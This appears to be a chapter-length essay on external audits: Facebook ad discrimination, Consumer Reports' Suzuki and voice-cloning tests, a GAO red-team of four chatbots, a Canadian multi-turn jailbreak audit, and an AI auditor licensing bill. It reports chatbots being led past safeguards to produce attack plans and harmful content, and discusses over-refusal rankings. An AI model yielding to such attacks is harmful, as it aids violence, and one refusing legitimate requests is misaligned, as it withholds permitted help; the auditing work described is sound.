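In October 2016 ProPublica bought a Facebook advertisement aimed at people looking for a home. It excluded anyone Facebook had labelled as having an "affinity" for African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic people. Facebook approved it within 15 minutes, although the US Fair Housing Act prohibits racial discrimination in housing advertisements.

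Two weeks later Facebook promised to stop advertisers from using these labels for housing, jobs and credit. In November 2017 ProPublica tested Facebook again with dozens of rental advertisements that excluded groups such as African Americans, Jews and Spanish speakers. Facebook approved every one, a failure that would have gone unnoticed without the second test.

Others then ran their own tests. Washington State's attorney general opened an investigation after ProPublica's first article, and his staff submitted 20 advertisements that excluded ethnic minorities, all of which Facebook approved. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, invented a property company to place discriminatory advertisements, and sued Facebook in March 2018. The test was cheap and easy to repeat, so neither the state nor the alliance had to rely on ProPublica's evidence.

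| Date | What happened | Time since the first article |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | ProPublica published its first test | – |
| November 2017 | ProPublica showed that the promised fix had failed | 1 year 1 month |
| July 2018 | Facebook signed a binding agreement with Washington State | 1 year 9 months |
| March 2019 | Facebook settled with civil rights groups and others | 2 years 5 months |
| June 2022 | Meta, as the company was now called, settled with the US Justice Department | 5 years 8 months |
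| January 2023 | Meta began using a new delivery system for housing advertisements | 6 years 2 months |

The 2019 settlement also covered complaints about job advertisements. Facebook paid just under $5 million and agreed to build a separate system for housing, job and credit advertisements, in which advertisers could not target people by age, sex or postcode. ProPublica deserves much of the credit, because its articles identified the fault and prompted the state's investigation, and the settlement removed the kind of tool it had tested. The plaintiffs deserve credit too, because Facebook had responded to the articles only with a promise, which it failed to keep.

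The settlement restricted what advertisers could choose, but Facebook's software still decided which eligible users saw each advertisement. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) tested this by paying for job advertisements with identical target audiences. Facebook showed the advertisements for timber industry jobs to an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, while the audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% female. An employer could therefore reach very few women without excluding anyone.

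Some of the same researchers then examined a tool that Facebook had adapted to comply with the settlement. The tool found people who resembled an advertiser's existing customers without directly using characteristics such as age or sex. Its audiences were still skewed by age and sex nearly as much as before, because other information about people can reveal both.

The Justice Department's 2022 settlement dealt with both problems. Meta dropped the tool and agreed to build a system that compares the people who have seen a housing advertisement with those eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery to reduce the difference. By the end of 2023 the difference had to be no more than 10% for 91.7% of housing advertisements when measured by sex, and for 81% when measured by estimated race or ethnicity, with an outside reviewer checking the figures.

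The academic audits' contribution to this is difficult to judge. The housing department accused Facebook of discriminatory delivery in March 2019, a few days before Ali and colleagues released their paper, so publication did not prompt the charge. But the paper supplied public evidence for it while the government was preparing its case. The civil penalty was only $115,054, the most the Act allowed, so Meta had far more reason to worry about continued litigation than about the fine.

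### Suzuki sues

Testers can also be sued. In 1988 Consumer Reports rated the Suzuki Samurai, a small off-road vehicle, "not acceptable" because it tipped up in an emergency-swerving test. Sales fell sharply. The federal road safety regulator declined to order a recall and criticised the test as unscientific. Suzuki sued the publisher, Consumers Union, in 1996, after the magazine mentioned the test again in an anniversary issue.

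Suzuki alleged that the testers had wanted its Samurai to fail. The car had repeatedly got through the usual course. It then tipped up when another member of staff drove it, and the testers changed the course to reproduce this. Suzuki also had evidence that an editor had said he would roll the car himself if nobody else could.

Altering a test is a sensible way to investigate an unexpected fault, but a tester determined to get a bad result would also do it. Consumers Union's best defence was that rival vehicles had not tipped up when it drove them through the altered course. Some AI auditors are open to the same accusation. Alexander and colleagues, for example, rewrote their scenarios when the first version showed no bias.

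To win, Suzuki had to show that Consumers Union knew its claims were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A judge dismissed the case in 2000, but a divided appeal court revived it in 2002, ruling that a jury could reasonably find that the test was rigged. The Supreme Court declined to intervene, and the two sides settled in July 2004. Consumers Union paid Suzuki nothing and stood by its test, but said it had never meant to imply that the Samurai rolled over easily in routine driving.

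The lawsuit lasted eight years, and a volunteer project could not have paid for even one of them. AlgorithmWatch ended its Instagram study although Facebook never sued. Some states now let defendants get weak lawsuits over public speech dismissed early, and such a law helped the Center for Countering Digital Hate when X sued it. Volunteers can also prepare for a lawsuit by writing down the pass mark before testing, recording every run and explaining any change to the test.

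### Six voice-cloning services

Consumer Reports has also tested AI services that copy a person's voice from a short recording. Scammers can use these services to phone people and pose as a relative in trouble. *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, which Consumer Reports published in March 2025, found that four of the six companies did not take basic steps to prevent unauthorised cloning.

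In May 2025, Justin Brookman, the organisation's director of technology policy, described the test to a US Senate subcommittee (*Statement of Justin Brookman*, 2025). The researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice from publicly available audio. They succeeded easily with ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify, which only asked them to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to clone the voice. Descript and Resemble AI required the user to speak a specific phrase before making a clone.

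A single attempt per service showed that four of the six had no technical check on consent, but it could not show how well the other two companies' checks worked. Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* relays a higher count, in which five of the six had safeguards that were easy to bypass.

Brookman recommended that companies verify consent by having the speaker record a unique script. He also wanted them to collect customers' credit card details, so that investigators could trace fraudulent audio, and to block phrases that scammers commonly use. He asked Congress for stronger enforcement and clearer rules on the responsibilities of companies that supply such tools. Consumer Reports separately petitioned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) because, it said, no federal rule specifically covered AI voice impersonation.

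In June 2024 Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone’s Voice Without Consent* had already reported on tests of eight voice-cloning services and called PlayHT the most permissive. In April 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan cited both investigations in letters to voice-cloning companies, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026). She asked ElevenLabs how it verified consent, how many users it had banned over scams and how often people got past its block on cloning public figures. Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny* notes that her questions closely match Consumer Reports' recommendation on scam phrases.

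The test clearly influenced the questions in a senator's letter, but such a letter doesn't oblige a company to act. ElevenLabs answered that it had "a comprehensive set of safeguards", according to Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026). Lovo, Speechify and another company, VEED, did not immediately respond to Axios.

Speechify later made the change Consumer Reports had wanted most, at least in its API. Developers could previously clone a voice by submitting the speaker's name and email address as a declaration of consent. According to Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*, the company switched this method off on 23 September 2026. The speaker must now read out a phrase that Speechify supplies. The company checks the words and rejects the recording if the voice is not the one being cloned.

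| Possible influence on Speechify | Date | Time before the switch-off |
|---|---|---|
| Proof News' tests | June 2024 | 27 months |
| Consumer Reports' test | March 2025 | 18 months |
| Senator Hassan's letters | April 2026 | 5 months |
| A complaint by the Consumer Federation of America | July 2026 | 2 months |

The complaint is the most likely trigger for the change. The Consumer Federation of America (2026), an alliance of consumer groups, accused Speechify of unfair and deceptive practices under the FTC Act, and in the full complaint it criticises the reliance on users' own declarations of consent. Speechify gave developers much less than its usual 12 months' notice of the change, which suggests it was in a hurry. But Speechify mentions no outside critic and says only that cloning a voice without checking consent is "a safety liability". According to its list of changes, it also blocks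 API requests from some jurisdictions to clone voices, so it may have been responding to several legal risks.

Consumer Reports therefore plausibly influenced the repair, but indirectly. It had publicised the fault and proposed the remedy, but Speechify made no visible change until others applied pressure. The repair is also incomplete, because voices cloned under the old rules still work. The announcement concerns the API, so the app would need a separate test. A retest should also check whether a scammer can make the required recording with a rival's voice-cloning service.

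### Congress's auditors test four chatbots

Hassan also commissioned a test of chatbots from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress. In spring 2026 its staff posed as ordinary users and tried to get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan attacks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, reports that all four produced feasible plans, each in under 12 hours. Every platform's safeguards reacted at some point, for example by refusing a request or suspending an account, but staff got round them with common techniques. GAO checked the plans through its own research and surveillance and by consulting experts.

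ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the investigators assigned each platform at random to one of two types of attack and ran the test once on each. A single run can't show how often the safeguards would fail. The results also can't show which company's safeguards are strongest, since the platforms did not all face the same task.

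GAO says the information was not new, but that the chatbots assembled it in hours rather than the weeks or months it would otherwise take. This is the report's most important claim and the hardest to judge from four runs. Giving the same tasks to investigators with only a search engine would provide a direct comparison.

GAO also did not disclose which platform produced which plan. This makes the test harder to copy, but customers cannot use the results to choose a safer chatbot, and no company has to answer for a particular failure. All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. GAO is better placed than a charity to check this with a retest, because Congress can request and fund one.

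### An audit written for a bill

On 10 June 2026 the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, which would create a Digital Safety Commission and give chatbot companies legal duties to protect users. Fifteen days later three McGill University researchers, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), published *Online Harms AI Audit*, which tested four chatbots against the bill's categories of harm. The test covered six of the seven categories in English and French, and left out child sexual abuse material because of its legal status.

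They ran 420 conversations in which an automated attacker tried over several turns to obtain harmful content, and 145 of them (35%) fully succeeded. Through the API, the attacks succeeded 62% of the time against both ChatGPT and Gemini, but only 2% against Claude Haiku. In the consumer apps, they succeeded 67% of the time against Gemini and 5% against Meta AI, whose filter blocked many requests before the model could answer.

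With about 60 conversations per system, the margin of error around 62% is roughly 12 points. Chance cannot explain a 60-point gap, but it could explain most of the smaller differences, such as ChatGPT's API failing in 67% of English conversations and 57% of French ones.

ChatGPT's app did better than its API, at 38%. But the app mostly ran GPT-5.3-mini, and sometimes GPT-5.5, while the researchers had tested GPT-5.3-chat through the API. They concede that they cannot tell whether the app's extra protections or the different models made it safer. The result supports their recommendation to regulate the product that people use, including the company's choice of model.

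The bill already included chatbots, so the audit did not persuade the government to add them. It could still help a regulator set a minimum standard, because it provides a test based on the law's categories and evidence that at least two companies can keep the failure rate to 5% or less on some of their products. That evidence weakens any argument by other companies that a strict standard is technically impossible. The researchers openly favour legislation, which is a good reason for someone else to repeat the test before a regulator relies on it.

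### A licence to audit

Obernolte and Trahan (2026), a Republican and a Democrat in the US House of Representatives, have proposed that licensed outsiders audit the largest AI developers. Their *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* calls these auditors "independent verification organizations". They would check whether a developer was complying with the Act's transparency and audit requirements, and whether its precautions against catastrophic risk were adequate.

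The draft defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had over $50 million in revenue the previous year. A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in specified ways such as helping to make a biological weapon. Precautions are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining catastrophic risk. Two competent auditors could easily disagree about whether they do, because there is no agreed way to measure either the benefits or the risk.

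The proposal would also write CAISI, the government's AI testing office, into law and have it analyse the audit reports. The legal basis would make it harder for a new administration to reorganise the office at will.

Volunteers without a licence could not carry out these audits, though they could continue their own. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes most of what volunteers look for. It would partly cover the GAO's subject, but not the bad financial advice that Which? found or an AI's refusal to mock a president.

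The text dated 2 June 2026 was a discussion draft, with the bill number and committee left blank. Any bill that this Congress does not pass will lapse when the next one meets in January 2027, so the sponsors would then have to introduce the proposal again.

### Which routes are open to AI auditors

The threat of lost sales is stronger where customers pay. A car buyer who follows Consumer Reports' advice shifts thousands of dollars from one manufacturer to another, while someone who gives up a free chatbot costs its vendor very little. Claude Code's users include professional programmers with expensive subscriptions and employers who can switch to a rival, and Anthropic reversed its changes within weeks of their complaints.

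Steel and colleagues argue that competition corrects excessive caution but not harm. People abandon a chatbot that refuses too much, but harming someone rarely loses the company a customer, and often nobody else hears about it. Their claim about harm is convincing, but the one about caution is less so, because Anthropic has stayed near the bottom of SpeechMap's ranking without any obvious attempt to climb.

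Anthropic's low ranking also shows why chatbot ratings are hard for the public to use, because the same company had the lowest failure rate in the Canadian audit. Both results can be accurate, since models score well on SpeechMap by complying with contentious requests and score well in the Canadian audit by refusing harmful ones. Car buyers do not face this problem with brakes, because everyone wants a shorter stopping distance. A tester could give the same models both kinds of request and publish both scores side by side. Customers could then see which models refuse harmful requests without refusing legitimate ones.

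Frequent model updates weaken regulation more than they weaken ratings. A volunteer can rerun a test in a day, but the government took nearly six years to settle with Meta over housing advertisements. Most chatbot models on sale at the start of such a long case would be withdrawn before it ended. The 2022 settlement avoided this problem by setting targets for the results of Meta's system instead of prescribing how the software should work. A regulator could do the same for chatbots by setting a maximum failure rate that applies to every new model.

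Regulators can also reverse their decisions. Brookman's testimony cites the FTC's 2024 case against Rytr, whose AI tool could write unlimited fake reviews. Consumer Reports supported the settlement, but in December 2025 the FTC set aside its own order, citing the administration's AI policy.

ProPublica could point to a 1968 law that plainly prohibited what Facebook had approved, but few AI auditors have such a clear law to cite. Courts have often protected platforms from liability for what their users post, but a chatbot writes its own answers, so the same protection may not apply. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.AI over a teenager's death to proceed. The parties later agreed to settle, which left the legal question open.

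The legal routes are most promising for audits that find conduct the law already forbids, such as housing discrimination or deceptive claims about a product's safeguards. An auditor who suspects such conduct can design the test around the wording of the law, as the Canadian researchers did with their bill. SpeechMap has no such law to use, because American law does not generally require a private company's chatbot to write a satirical poem. It has to rely on customers who care about refusals, or on a vendor that already wants to reduce them, as xAI did.
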